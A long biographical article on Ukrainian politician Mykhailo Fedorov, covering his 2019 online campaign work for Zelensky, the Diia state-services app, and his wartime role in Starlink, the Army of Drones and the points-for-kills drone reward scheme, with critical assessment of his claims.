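# Mykhailo Fedorov: from digital marketing to Ukraine's digital and defence ministries

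## Zaporizhzhia, the marketing agency and the 2019 campaign

Mykhailo Fedorov (born 21 January 1991) is a Ukrainian politician and businessman. He ran the online side of Volodymyr Zelensky's 2019 presidential campaign, and on 29 August 2019 he became Ukraine's first Minister of Digital Transformation, with the rank of deputy prime minister. He held that ministry until 13 January 2026. He also took on innovation, education and science in March 2023 and became First Deputy Prime Minister in July 2025. As digital minister, he oversaw Diia, the government's app for documents and public services, and helped start the Army of Drones, a wartime programme to buy drones and train their operators. He was Minister of Defence from 14 January to 15 July 2026 and has since founded a defence technology company.

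Fedorov's rise depended on Zelensky's. Zelensky took a law degree but made his career in comedy, as Kharyton recounts in *Performing Identity in Political Campaigning* (2024). His troupe, Kvartal 95, dates from 1997 and grew into a production company. In 2015 he began playing the lead in *Servant of the People*, a television series about a schoolteacher who becomes president after a video of his tirade against corruption spreads online. On New Year's Eve 2018 he announced that he was running for president. Despite having no political experience, he beat the incumbent, Petro Poroshenko, on 21 April 2019 with 73% of the vote. His new party took its name from the series.

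Ukraine's president nominates the ministers of defence and foreign affairs, the prime minister nominates the others, and the Verkhovna Rada, the 450-seat parliament, votes on the appointments. Dismissing a minister also takes a vote of the Rada, and when a prime minister resigns, the rest of the cabinet goes too. In July 2019 Zelensky's party, Servant of the People, won 254 seats, enough to pass such votes alone, which gave him unusual influence over both kinds of nomination. Fedorov entered the Rada on the party's list but was a deputy for only one day, because ministers may not sit in parliament.

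### From student politics to SMMSTUDIO

Fedorov comes from Vasylivka, a town in the Zaporizhzhia region of south-eastern Ukraine. He studied at the Faculty of Sociology and Management of Zaporizhzhia National University from 2009 to 2014, according to a biography published by the conference organiser Yalta European Strategy. In 2012 he won the title of "student mayor of Zaporizhzhia" at a student festival; the post was not part of the city's government. At about the same time he started Active-Z, a youth movement that was the largest in the city, according to a biography the OECD published while he was a minister.

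Fedorov first ran for parliament in October 2014, with a party called 5.10. Its founder, Hennadiy Balashov, wanted to replace the whole tax system with the two taxes that gave the party its name, a 5% sales tax and a 10% payroll tax. Its slogan was that the state should get out of the economy. Fedorov was number 166 on the party's list, too low to expect a seat, and the party got 0.42% of the vote, below the 5% threshold. His low place on the list is weak evidence of libertarian convictions, though his later talk of destroying bureaucracy might have originated in his time with the party.

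Fedorov made his living from SMMSTUDIO (SMM stands for social media marketing), an agency that the Ukrainian news site NikVesti says specialised in internet marketing. His official biographies disagree about when it began. The OECD's says he founded it at 22, which would mean 2013 or the first weeks of 2014, while Yalta European Strategy's says he was founder and chief executive from 2015 to 2019. He may have traded before registering a company, though neither biography offers that explanation or names a client. *Mykhailo Fedorov*, a profile by the news site Obozrevatel, reports that the agency worked on joint projects with Kvartal Concert, a company that Zelensky owned. So Fedorov came to the campaign as a business contact of the candidate. In 2018 he was also chief operating officer of Superludi ("Superhumans"), an educational media project.

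### How the online campaign worked

By his own account, Fedorov joined Zelensky's team a week before the candidacy became public. He explained his methods in *Zelenskiy's Head Digital Marketer on Their Winning Election Campaign*, an April 2019 interview with the independent broadcaster Hromadske. The campaign held no rallies and put up no street stalls, he said, so supporters who wanted to help had to do so online. He judged every project by how many people it drew in.

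First the campaign needed an audience that it could reach directly. Fedorov chose Telegram, a messaging app on which a channel delivers posts to its subscribers. He thought it was the hardest network to grow on, and reasoned that if his team could build an audience there, it could do the same on the others. The campaign used its Facebook and Instagram pages largely to send people to the Telegram channel. Contests brought in more people, with supporters competing to design the best set of stickers or to win a cup, a T-shirt or a meeting with the candidate. The campaign published some material only on Telegram, and the channel got free publicity when the media picked it up.

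Fedorov's team then set up a contact centre. They advertised for staff on the channel, asked applicants for video résumés, and took on mostly students who were finishing university. Volunteers around the country, rather than the staff at headquarters, answered voters' questions. A voter typed a question for Zelensky into a website and left a telephone number. A volunteer, who might never have met anyone from the campaign, picked up the question, looked for the answer in an electronic manual called the "Ze Book", and rang the voter back. The manual expanded a ten-point programme into hundreds of pages on subjects such as tariffs, taxes and business. Fedorov had feared that opponents would sign up as volunteers and talk nonsense to undecided voters. He told Hromadske that none did, but he also said that the volunteers worked without any contact with headquarters, so it is unclear how he could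 know.

Meanwhile, supporters set up their own pages and groups on Facebook, Instagram and Telegram, about 2,000 in the first two months by Fedorov's count. He added the people who ran them to a shared chat with the campaign's regional offices and used webinars to teach them how to maintain a page, talk to followers and keep them interested. The most active came to Kyiv for further training. The campaign could then distribute its material through pages and groups it did not formally own.

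The last piece was a chatbot called ZeLiudy ("ZePeople"). Fedorov had the idea on his sofa, when he saw Zelensky himself arguing in the comments under a report by Pryamyi, a television channel linked to Poroshenko, and wished he could send 5,000 people to back him up. Supporters subscribed with one click. When a hostile story or post appeared, the chatbot sent them a link and asked them to say what they thought, without supplying any wording. An early trial targeted a journalist whose online polls pitted him against the candidates. According to Fedorov, the journalist deleted his poll within a minute or two and complained of an attack by "ZeBots". The commenters may all have been real people, but to their target, a crowd summoned by chatbot must have looked much like a bot attack.

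Fedorov claimed that the campaign had 600,000 volunteers and sent them 10 million emails, or roughly 17 each. The volunteer figure covers everyone who had applied and exchanged messages with the campaign, a much broader group than those who made calls or ran pages. Outside observers confirm parts of his account. In *Leading Ukraine Candidate Fights 'Fakes With Fakes'*, Miller (2019) found about a dozen young volunteers in the digital headquarters that March, hunting for impostor accounts and trying to hold off bots.

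Paid advertising, which Fedorov hardly mentioned, was a large part of the work. Democracy Reporting International's *Jekyll and Hyde Campaigning* examined Facebook's public archive of political advertisements for 18 March to 21 April 2019. Zelensky's team spent $84,278 through his official page, against $64,817 through Poroshenko's two, and divided its audience far more finely. On 20 and 21 April alone it ran more than a thousand short-lived advertisements, each for a narrow age group and region. Residents of Odesa saw a text addressed to Odesa; people of parenting age read about their children's future, and older people about their grandchildren. Those two days were the official day of silence and polling day, when Ukrainian law forbids campaigning. Democracy Reporting International concluded that the team seemed to have broken the law and found no sign that anyone had enforced it.

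### The dispute over bots

Two days before the run-off, the investigative outlet Bihus.info published a report based on leaked Telegram messages from Zelensky's staff. The Ukrainian Week's *Between the officious and the odious* (2019) recounts one exchange in which Fedorov asked Serhiy Shefir, Zelensky's business partner, for 240,000 hryvnias (about $9,000) "for bots to protect us against attacks". Kyiv Post's *Investigation reveals more links between Zelenskiy’s team and oligarch Kolomoisky* alleged, based on the leak, that Shefir was paying for social media bots in cash, outside the official campaign budget, which is illegal in Ukraine.

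The journalists admitted that the leak was partly meant to damage Zelensky before the vote, and according to Hromadske's *Investigation Reveals Zelenskiy's Alleged Movers and Shakers*, they hinted that their source had ties to Poroshenko's team. They also said that other sources had confirmed what they published. Zelensky's team at first refused to comment.

Fedorov responded a few days later in the Hromadske interview. He said his department had never used bots to write comments and didn't need to, because it could count on 15 comments from real people for every one by a bot. He said the 240,000 hryvnias had paid for a system that immediately sent Facebook and YouTube requests to ban hostile fake accounts. This explanation fits the leaked message, which mentions protection, but does not quite match the account in The Ukrainian Week, which identified the system as ZeLiudy, a tool for summoning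 human commenters. It also doesn't resolve the question of the cash. When the interviewer asked what the campaign had cost, Fedorov gave no figure. The leaked message alone is not enough to establish what the money bought, which would take an invoice or the software itself.

Fedorov spoke of attacks on the campaign by nearly a million bots and by three networks, in Turkey, Russia and Ukraine, but gave no evidence for either number. There is better evidence that somebody was spending heavily on covert attacks. Democracy Reporting International found that six anti-Zelensky pages had spent about $190,000 on Facebook advertisements, while five anti-Poroshenko pages had spent under $9,000. Several of the anti-Zelensky pages gave the same telephone number and address as Poroshenko's official ones. Hromadske's *$250,000 Spent on Dirt Against Poroshenko’s Presidential Opponents* reports a figure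 of similar magnitude from the watchdog Chesno. In July 2020 Facebook removed a network of fake accounts that it linked to Postmen, a marketing agency that Poroshenko's campaign had paid. Graphika's *Postmen, Knocked* describes the network as attacking Zelensky and the third main candidate, Yulia Tymoshenko, but according to RFE/RL, Facebook said that the accounts had both criticised and supported all three candidates.

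Zelensky's side had its own fakes, though no evidence so far links them to Fedorov. In 2021 Facebook took down a set of pages promoting Servant of the People. DFRLab's *Facebook removes Ukrainian pages promoting Zelensky’s political party* (2021) showed that the oldest, "Old politicians", had run advertisements against Poroshenko in March 2019, but it had only 8,443 followers when Facebook removed it. The research group VoxUkraine found nearly 28,000 fake accounts commenting on Zelensky's Facebook page, the most for any Ukrainian politician, and this larger figure is often cited in the argument. The count covers 1 May to 8 July 2019, after the presidential election, and VoxUkraine did not identify who controlled the accounts. Since 48% of all comments on the page were negative, some of the fakes may well have been attacking him.

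### How much the online campaign can explain

Fedorov was fairly modest on this point. He told Hromadske that when he started, Zelensky already had "100 percent recognition" from his concerts and television series, and voters already felt they knew his values. He said a digital strategy shapes and strengthens what already exists, and could not have made just anyone president. Poroshenko tried to copy the model in the last three weeks, with a registration site and a Telegram drive, but Fedorov thought the attempt failed because Poroshenko lacked popular support. The interviewer added that *Servant of the People* was on television during the campaign, even on the day of silence, and reached people who used neither Instagram nor Telegram. In March 2019 only half of Ukrainian adults used Facebook, and 27% used Instagram.

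The best independent test comes from Zakharchenko, Maksimtsova and colleagues (2019), in *Under the Conditions of Non-Agenda Ownership*. They collected 297,771 public posts about the two finalists from 11 to 15 April 2019, drew a random thousand and coded the 958 relevant ones by hand. The two camps had written almost equal numbers of posts, but those by Poroshenko's supporters received 80% of the likes, shares and comments. A handful of posts by well-known bloggers accounted for this entire lead in engagement. Poroshenko got only 24% of the vote six days after the sample closed, so visible popularity on social media did not win the election.

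This weakens the simple claim that digital campaigning won the election, but it does not show that Fedorov's work was useless. Poroshenko had spent years cultivating the opinion leaders of Ukrainian Facebook, politically active users who had connected during the 2013–14 revolution. Zelensky's campaign bypassed them and appealed to people who preferred pictures to long texts and did not read the bloggers. Zakharchenko and colleagues found that it relied on regional Facebook groups and on groups in messaging apps, the network Fedorov says he trained. Much of that traffic was private, so their sample did not include it. The same channels also carried falsehoods. Fact-checkers had already debunked at least three of the most common messages among Zelensky's supporters, including a theory that the Ukrainian army had lost battles on purpose to raise the price of coal. The study does not trace these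 falsehoods to campaign headquarters.

The paper puts more weight on Zelensky's refusal to take positions. Poroshenko was identified with patriotic issues and Tymoshenko with social ones, while Zelensky avoided specifics and so could attract voters who wanted opposite things. Even among users who posted patriotic views, about a quarter backed him to punish the incumbent. Kharyton gives the online campaign more credit, citing the 81 posts on Zelensky's Facebook page between his announcement and his victory. They drew 8,230 reactions on average, and one video, which answered a fake news campaign against him, was shared 70,000 times. But Poroshenko's side also drew plenty of reactions and gained little from them.

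Volodymyr Yermolenko, editor-in-chief of the online platform UkraineWorld, said the campaign succeeded by turning an entertainment audience into an electorate, and his explanation seems closest to the truth. His team studied social media in May and June 2019 and found Kvartal 95 hashtags throughout the posts of Zelensky's fans. Television had built that audience over some fifteen years. Fedorov's department gave its members things to do and reminded them to vote, but no study has yet measured how many votes this added.

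Fedorov told Hromadske that he did not need a seat in an office because he had a business to run. In May 2019 he became an outside adviser to the president. By the end of August he was a minister, responsible for Zelensky's promise of a "state in a smartphone".

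## Building the digital ministry and the Diia app, from 2019

Fedorov was 28 when he took charge of the new ministry in August 2019. Zelensky had described the project three months earlier, in a speech to technology workers in Kyiv. *I dream about a state in a smartphone* (President of Ukraine, 2019) reports that he said digital technology cost much less than maintaining a bureaucracy, and that UN data put Ukraine behind Kazakhstan, Belarus and Russia in e-government. The ministry's targets for 2024 were to put every public service online, provide 20% of them automatically, with no official involved, and let people apply on one form for everything they needed in a given "life situation". It also aimed to bring fast internet to 95% of settlements, teach six million people digital skills, and raise the technology industry's share of GDP from 4% to 10%.

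Fedorov's Ministry of Digital Transformation replaced the State Agency on E-governance, which had already been moving services online and had a system, Trembita, that let government databases exchange data. The ministry's *Результати оцінки ефективності бюджетної програми*, an evaluation of its own spending in 2020, counts 20 electronic services introduced in 2019, out of 45 that an earlier plan required. Fedorov had more political backing than the agency. He told Kyiv Post in December 2019 that whenever Zelensky or his chief of staff called, they first asked where the "state in a smartphone" was.

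That August he and his team prepared 35 draft laws. Once he became a minister, he decided that passing laws first would take 20 years, so he looked for services he could launch through gaps in existing law. This helps explain how Diia grew so fast, and why digital passports appeared almost a year before parliament passed a law on them.

On 5 November 2019 Fedorov complained publicly that the state budget had no money for the "state in a smartphone" project. The prime minister, Oleksiy Honcharuk, replied the next day that there was enough to launch it in 2020, because every ministry had planned for digitisation and Fedorov's had its own budget. The accounts for 2020 mostly support Fedorov's complaint. His ministry spent 146.3 million hryvnias (about $5.4 million) through the programme that covered its running costs. About 93% of this went on running the ministry, mainly on wages, and most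 of the 10.1 million hryvnias for information technology went on servers, laptops and other equipment. Other budget lines may have paid for software, but in a 2020 Kyiv Post interview, *Ambitious Fedorov aims to show how Ukraine will prosper in digital revolution*, he put his whole yearly budget at only $5.7 million.

Foreign donors made up much of the difference. American, Swiss, EU and Canadian aid programmes had financed the ministry from the beginning, and Ukrainian technology companies, including EPAM, Sigma and Kitsoft, worked on Diia for free. Fedorov said his team boasted of spending nothing from the state budget on its projects, but that he was ashamed of it. In December 2020 Sweden and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) added a three-year project worth 128 million hryvnias, according to UNDP's *Ukraine to receive UAH 128 million for digitalization of services* (2020).

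### How Diia works

Diia means "action" and is also short for "the state and me". The phone app holds documents and offers some services, while the web portal offers more. About 20,000 drivers signed up to test the app from 16 December 2019. It opened to everyone on 6 February 2020 with two documents, the driving licence and the car registration certificate. Fedorov chose them because almost any driver would want them on a phone. He was building an audience first, as he had on Telegram during the campaign.

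New users usually prove their identity through BankID, which lets a customer's bank confirm it online. The app then requests the person's records from state registers through Trembita and displays the returned data as a document. The records stay in separate databases, according to Biometric Update's *Ukraine's digital ID app Diia continues to attract attention*. Anyone checking a document can scan a code on the screen instead of relying on the displayed image.

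Applications and contracts require an electronic signature called Diia.Signature. To create one, according to SUD.UA's *How to Create a Diia Signature*, the user holds the phone against an identity card, biometric passport or residence permit so that the phone can read the chip, then has their face checked by camera and chooses a six-digit PIN. After that, the user needs only the PIN to sign. A bank or other company can also ask a customer for a document through Diia. The customer approves the request with the signature, and the company receives a PDF or, as Diia's *Document sharing* describes, loads the data straight into its own system.

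Digital passports appeared in the app in April 2020, under an experimental government resolution. On 30 March 2021 parliament voted to give them legal force from 23 August that year. UNIAN's *Ukraine becomes world's first country to equate e-passports to paper IDs* reports that people may present them wherever the law requires a paper passport, which includes post offices and banks. According to parliament's summary, the main exceptions are crossing the state border and entering or leaving occupied territory, although UNIAN notes that citizens may use a digital passport to prove their identity when entering Ukraine. After the invasion the government added a simpler "eDocument", valid only under martial law.

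The eMalyatko service ("e-baby") shows how Diia bundles services. In the paper process, the parents of a newborn take a medical certificate from the hospital and their passports to a civil registry office, which registers the birth and issues a birth certificate. They then use that certificate at other offices to apply for the state's childbirth payment, register the child's address, and get a tax number. Much of the information they give each office is already in another office's records.

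With eMalyatko, a parent logs in to the portal and fills in one form with the child's name, medical certificate details, address and a bank account for the payment, then selects the services the family wants and signs electronically. The portal sends the application to the registry office. Once the birth is registered, other authorities can use that record instead of asking the family for copies. Parents still get a paper birth certificate. More than 600,000 parents had used the service by December 2024. It meets the 2019 goal of one form for one life situation, but it is not fully automatic because an official still registers the birth.

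### Growth, Diia.City and payments

By April 2020 the portal offered 27 services. One let people register as self-employed in ten minutes, according to the President of Ukraine's *One can now become an entrepreneur online in 10 minutes* (2020). By the end of that year the portal had 50 services and the app had more than six million users, twice the number Fedorov had called ideal a year earlier. The ministry reported 23 million users in October 2025. Its latest figures, given in RazomUA's *Every second adult Ukrainian in the app*, are over 24 million app users in 2026 and nearly 7 million portal users. Glavnoe's *Diia already has 23 million users* reports 33 documents and more than 70 services in the app, and Digital State UA's *Diia* reports more than 150 services on the portal.

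The meaning of "user" is unclear. Glavnoe equates 23 million users with 81% of Ukrainian adults. RazomUA's headline describes 24 million as "every second adult", but they would be at least two thirds of the 30 to 35 million adults it reports. The best check is an annual survey by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology. UNDP (2026) reports that 59% of respondents used electronic public services in 2025, up from 55% a year earlier, and 38% used none. Of those who used public services, 48% did so through Diia.

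These figures are hard to reconcile with 81% of adults using the app, even allowing for users abroad and people who don't think of showing a digital driving licence as using a service. The ministry's total probably includes many people who logged in once for one purpose. UNDP commissioned the survey in partnership with the ministry, so there was no obvious reason to understate Diia's reach. Publicity about individual services needs the same caution. In the first month of online marriage, in 2024, more than 1.1 million people tried the proposal feature, but 435 couples married.

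Cash payments gave people a strong reason to install the app. Under eAid, a programme that began during the pandemic, vaccinated people could claim 1,000 hryvnias through Diia to spend on things such as books, cinema tickets and gyms. After the invasion, the government also used Diia to pay 6,500 hryvnias each to about five million people in areas of active fighting, a total of 30.9 billion hryvnias. The most popular service in 2025 was a winter payment of 1,000 hryvnias, which drew over 14 million applications, according to RazomUA's *Diia 2025*. The state could hardly have paid so many people so quickly through offices, particularly in places under attack. But high demand for these payments is poor evidence that people prefer digital government in general.

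Diia.City, which is separate from the app, is a legal and tax regime for technology companies that the ministry proposed in May 2020 and opened in February 2022. Ukrainian software firms had long hired programmers as self-employed contractors because that kept taxes low. Diia.City offers companies low taxes on ordinary employees too, along with better protection of intellectual property, and in return restricts the use of contractors. It grew from about 600 member companies in July 2023 to more than 4,100, with over 153,000 specialists, in April 2026. These figures show that companies find the terms attractive, but not whether the regime created jobs, because they don't separate new jobs from existing ones at firms that changed their paperwork to join.

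### The AI assistant

Fedorov presented Diia.AI to Zelensky on 1 September 2025. *The Ministry of Digital Transformation Team Presented New Digital Service Projects* (President of Ukraine, 2025) calls it the world's first AI assistant that provides government services. Many governments already had chatbots that answered questions, but Diia.AI is said to let users request and receive services in the portal's chat. It reportedly ran on Google's Gemini model at launch.

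In the Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Our goal is to launch AI in the Diia app*, Dmytro Ovcharenko, technical director of the ministry's AI centre, said the team would begin with the ten most popular services, since 20 services accounted for 70% of all requests. He also wanted the assistant to make suggestions, such as pointing out grants to someone registering a business. He described moving the assistant to phones as the biggest challenge, because the portal had about 6 million users a year and the app had more than 22 million. The ministry has since added the assistant to the app, and its *Diia.AI on mobile* lists paying traffic fines and issuing certificates of residence among the assistant's uses.

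### Results against the 2019 targets

Ukraine did not put every service online by 2024. In 2021 Fedorov still gave 100% as a goal for the next three years, in ITU's *Ukraine’s digital skills drive*, and in November 2025 he announced more services for 2026, as Babaiev reported in *Ukraine to roll out more digital services for citizens in 2026*. It is harder to say how far short the ministry fell, because a total of 150 services can't be turned into a percentage without a count of all services, and officials can split or merge services as they like. The usual figures for users, documents and services do not measure progress toward the 20% target for automatic provision.

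The government also missed a more specific promise. In October 2020 Zelensky said that from September 2021 no central government body would require any paper from citizens, according to the President of Ukraine's *Starting from September 2021, no institution of the central executive body will* (2020). When the app passed 21 million users, some five years after its launch, Ukrinform's *Over 21M Ukrainians now using Diia app* still described it as "gradually eliminating the need for photocopies". The ministry's evaluation put internet coverage at 62% of settlements for 2020, against a planned 80%. The ministry's training platform had 2.7 million users by December 2025, well below the six million people the ministry had meant to teach, though some may have learned elsewhere.

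Ukraine nevertheless rose from 69th in 2020 to 30th in 2024 in the UN's e-government survey, the ranking Zelensky had complained about. The ranking covers infrastructure and education as well as services, so Fedorov's ministry can claim only part of the credit.

How much money Diia has saved is less certain. Biometric Update reports an estimate by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, that Diia's economic and anti-corruption effects were worth $455 million in 2021 and $1.34 billion in 2022. Brookings' *Digital resilience in a time of war* (2024) relied in particular on an extensive interview with one of Fedorov's deputies and documents she supplied, so the estimate is not an independent audit. Fedorov's own claims need more caution. He told Kyiv Post in 2020 that his team had saved the government 3 to 4 billion hryvnias, well over $100 million, by finding abuses such as a private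 company's control of a state register. But the same article put the illegal activity the team had stopped at tens of thousands of dollars.

### Leaks, privacy and people offline

In May 2020 a Telegram chatbot began selling Ukrainians' passport details, and many people blamed Diia because some of the data resembled what the app displays. Fedorov replied that Diia could not have leaked a database because it did not have one. He added that the stolen data included details that were not in the app and had circulated for years on hidden websites. The cyber police also rejected the link to Diia. Fedorov's defence was plausible, but it left open the possibility that the data came from state registers. Kyiv Post reported that only 28% of Ukraine's more than 350 registers had security certificates.

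A more serious allegation came in January 2022, days after hackers defaced dozens of government websites, when sellers on a hacking forum offered files they said came from Diia. The ministry denied this and said someone had compiled the files from older leaks. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over that month's attacks, listing the state's digital services portal among the targets and alleging that the hackers had offered stolen data for sale. The charges make a breach of the portal more credible than the ministry allowed, but they do not prove that the files on the forum were genuine.

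The ministry's privacy defence is also too broad. In Ukrinform's *Personal data of Diia gov't e-services app users inaccessible to third parties*, Mstyslav Banik, the ministry's head of electronic services, called Diia a gateway and said it did not collect user data. EUMP's *What's wrong with Diia* pointed out that the app's own privacy notice says the ministry stores personal data. Diia can leave the main records in the registers and still keep information about its users, which can also be sensitive.

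EUMP also argued that Diia's checks were too weak for its most important documents, such as passports. The ministry later strengthened its checks, at least for signatures. Until 2026, a user could activate a signature with a photograph and data already in the system. dev.ua's *Diya.Pydpys" is switching to NFC and will require a physical passport* attributes the new requirement for a physical document to growing digital threats.

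Keeping the records in separate registers became a problem on 19 December 2024, when a cyberattack that Ukrainian officials blamed on Russia took down the Justice Ministry's registers, including those for births, marriages, companies and property. The app kept working, but people could not use services that depended on those registers, such as company registration, until the ministry restored them over the following weeks. Officials said they had backups and had lost no data. Fedorov had told Kyiv Post in 2020 that he wanted to bring the registers together in one protected place. That might have made them easier to defend, but it would also have created a central database, and his response to the leaks was that no such database existed.

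The app is of little use to people without a smartphone or an internet connection, and Brookings wrote in 2024 that millions of Ukrainians were still offline. In response, the ministry offers free online courses and runs a network of offices, the Diia Centres, where staff handle the same kinds of business in person. Blind users had to wait longest for the portal. According to UNDP's *Ministry of Digital Transformation improves Diia portal, making it more accessible* (2025), the ministry did not finish making it meet accessibility standards until December 2025. Fedorov left for the defence ministry a month later.

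## Technology for the war, 2022 to 2025

When Russia launched its full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022, Fedorov had a ministry full of technologists, an app that millions of people used, and experience of organising strangers online, but no authority over the armed forces. He first used these resources to get help from foreign companies and volunteers. He then began raising money for drones, and by 2025 he was helping to decide which army units got them and which Russian targets earned the biggest rewards.

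### Starlink, the company appeals and ICANN

On 26 February 2022 Fedorov asked Elon Musk, the head of the rocket company SpaceX, for Starlink stations in a post on Twitter. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, requires only a dish and electricity at the user's end, so it can work where fighting has destroyed cables and phone masts. Musk replied that the service was active in Ukraine and more terminals were on their way. Mediaite's *Elon Musk Says Starlink Satellite Internet is Now Active Over Ukraine* (2022) reproduces both posts, dated 26 February, and puts the gap between them at over 11 hours; *Elon Musk activates Starlink internet service in Ukraine* (2022) puts it at about ten. In some accounts the reply took a day or two. Those accounts may be based on Kyiv time, in which the reply could have come after midnight, or on the arrival of the first terminals on 28 February, mistaken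 for the reply.

SpaceX had been trying to enter Ukraine for weeks before Fedorov's exchange with Musk. SpaceNews reports a talk that March by Gwynne Shotwell, the company's president, who said it had spent about a month and a half seeking "landing rights", the government's approval to offer the service. SpaceX was still waiting for the official letter when Russia invaded. "But then they tweeted," she said. "There's our permission." Fedorov's next post, quoted by Fortune (2022), thanked Ukraine's ambassador to the United States for swift decisions on authorisation and certification. SpaceX already had the idea of serving Ukraine, but Fedorov's earlier post took the place of the missing letter and probably saved valuable time. By 2023 Ukraine had more than 18,000 terminals.

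Fedorov's ministry also asked more than 600 companies to stop operating in Russia. About 150 responded, and 78 left the Russian market completely. One of his first targets was the payments company PayPal, which pulled out of Russia and started operating in Ukraine. It is hard to say how many of the 78 left because of him, since they also faced sanctions, payment problems and pressure from customers.

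His most drastic request went to ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's names and addresses. In a letter dated 28 February, Fedorov (2022) asked it to revoke the Russian domains .ru, .рф and .su, help revoke the certificates that let browsers connect securely to sites using them, and shut down the root servers in Moscow and St Petersburg, which help computers look up domain names. He said he would separately ask RIPE NCC, the registry that allocates internet addresses in the region, to withdraw those of its Russian members. He argued that Russian propaganda websites had made the invasion possible and that cutting them off would help people find reliable information elsewhere.

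ICANN refused within days. Its chief executive, Göran Marby, wrote that it had "no sanction-levying authority" and that its job was to keep the internet working. Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine’s Big Ask* suggests that Fedorov had misunderstood ICANN's powers. A more basic flaw in his reasoning was that revoking .ru would have taken down Russian sites that opposed the war along with the propaganda, and revoking certificates would have made visitors to the remaining sites easier to spy on.

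### Volunteers and donors

At the start of the invasion, the Ministry of Digital Transformation recruited volunteers for the IT Army of Ukraine, which attacked Russian websites. The organisers posted lists of tasks on Telegram, and volunteers carried them out from their own computers. Campaigns of this kind typically use distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many computers flood a site with requests until it stops responding. Fedorov had run something similar on a much smaller scale in 2019, when his campaign chatbot sent supporters to comment under hostile posts.

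Al-Majdalani (2026) points out in *Gamified War in Ukraine* that the volunteers' legal position was unclear. Civilians lose their protection under the laws of war for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities, and people following a task list at home may not know whether their work counts as direct participation.

eVorog ("e-enemy") is a chatbot for reporting Russian troop movements, war crimes, collaborators and suspicious objects such as mines. More than 350,000 people have used it. It confirms users' identities through Diia, which makes it harder for Russia to flood it with false reports. Once analysts have checked a report, Al-Majdalani explains, it goes into DELTA, the military's software for sharing a live picture of the battlefield, and may lead to an artillery or drone strike, though the sender sees none of this process.

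Fedorov was also responsible for United24, a platform that collects donations from around the world for defence and demining, medical aid and rebuilding. Early purchases included an evacuation helicopter, 44,000 helmets and 48,000 sets of body armour. United24 let a civilian ministry help supply the army, and it soon raised money for drones as well.

### From the Army of Drones to Brave1

In July 2022 Fedorov launched the Army of Drones with United24, according to a profile on the website The Public. The programme, run jointly with the General Staff, bought and repaired drones and trained people to fly them. It also took drones that the public already owned. Its purchase contracts were worth more than 1.1 billion hryvnias (about $30 million), according to an early count.

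His formal powers grew too. On 20 March 2023 parliament dismissed him as digital minister, and the next day it reappointed him as Deputy Prime Minister for Innovation, Education, Science and Technology and Minister of Digital Transformation. On 26 April the government launched Brave1, which funds and tests military inventions and connects their makers with the armed forces. On 17 July 2025 he became First Deputy Prime Minister in Yulia Svyrydenko's new cabinet and kept the digital ministry. He did not command troops in any of these posts, but his seat on Zelensky's war council mattered more than his titles when he wanted to change how the army distributed drones.

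Fedorov first proposed rewarding drone units with points in the summer of 2023, but the generals turned him down. "The idea seemed insane to them," he told Shuster (2025) in *How Ukraine Gamified Drone Warfare*. Nearly a year later he presented it to the war council, and Zelensky told the generals to carry it out. The scheme, called the Army of Drones Bonus or ePoints, began in August 2024.

### How the points scheme works

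A drone crew that hits a target uploads the footage to DELTA. By May 2026 each claim needed at least two supporting videos, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Analysts in an anonymous office block in Kyiv watch the footage, check the time stamps, and decide whether the crew hit the target or destroyed it. Destroying a target earns more points, which go to the unit rather than to individual soldiers. The analysts check thousands of claims a day, and BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* reports that well-hidden artillery is the hardest to judge.

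The unit then spends its points at Brave1 Market, an online shop that opened in April 2025 and that Fedorov compared to Amazon. Before the government connected the points system to the shop, units could exchange points for cash to buy equipment. Since August 2025 they have been able to order products directly from the manufacturer and leave reviews, while the state pays. Digital State UA's *Ukraine’s Brave1 Market* gives six days as the time the first such order, from the 3rd Assault Brigade, took to reach the front. Fedorov told Shuster that the average was about ten days. An American officer in Germany said that buying a new weapon through the Pentagon could take years.

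The tariff below comes from *Ukraine has gamified its war effort* (Barker, October 2025). The last column shows how many basic attack drones the points for each result would buy at 1.3 points apiece, the price Robert Brovdi, commander of Ukraine's drone forces, had given in June.

| Confirmed result | Points | Basic attack drones |
|---|---|---|
| Russian soldier wounded | 8 | 6 |
| Russian soldier killed | 12 | 9 |
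| Drone pilot wounded | 15 | 11 |
| Drone pilot killed | 25 | 19 |
| Tank damaged | 20 | 15 |
| Tank destroyed | 40 | 30 |
| Multiple rocket launcher destroyed | up to 70 | up to 53 |
| Soldier captured with a drone's help | 120 | 92 |

On 19 July 2025, a drone from the Achilles regiment struck two Russian soldiers on a motorcycle, earning the regiment up to 24 points. It could trade 24 points for 18 basic drones, or for five with thermal cameras at 4.5 points each. A Vampire, a heavy bomber drone, requires 43 points, so the regiment would need to kill two more soldiers to get one. Capturing a soldier earns ten times as many points as killing one because Ukraine can exchange prisoners.

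The government revises the points scale as the war changes. Killing an infantryman earned two points at the start, six from October 2024 and 12 from May 2025, according to Barker's dates. Russia had stopped sending columns of vehicles and was sending soldiers forward alone or in groups of two or three. Fedorov also raised the reward for shooting down Russian drones, hoping manufacturers would respond by making cheap interceptors. By late 2025 units could also earn points for spotting targets for others to hit, and for using ground robots to deliver supplies or evacuate the wounded.

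It isn't clear how much of this Fedorov himself decided. Shuster says he set the values in consultation with the generals, while The Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’* (2025) says the cabinet agreed them. Fedorov told the BBC that he could propose changes based on the data, but "the foundation is always military strategy". Even by the most modest of these accounts, he had a say in what the army's drone crews aimed at.

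By the end of October 2025, units had ordered more than 80,000 drones and electronic warfare systems, worth over $96 million. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market* reports that by June 2026 units had ordered more than 500,000 drones, and that all the equipment ordered was worth over 33 billion hryvnias (more than $700 million).

### Whether the points made units more effective

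*Points for kills* (Melkozerova, 2025) reports that Fedorov told a conference in April 2025 that raising the reward for killing infantry from two points to six had doubled the number of Russians killed in one month. He made the same claim to Shuster that spring, but gave the old reward as four points. The Guardian later reported that competing teams killed or wounded 18,000 Russians in September 2025, twice the number in October 2024, and attributed the rise partly to an increase in the reward from six points to 12.

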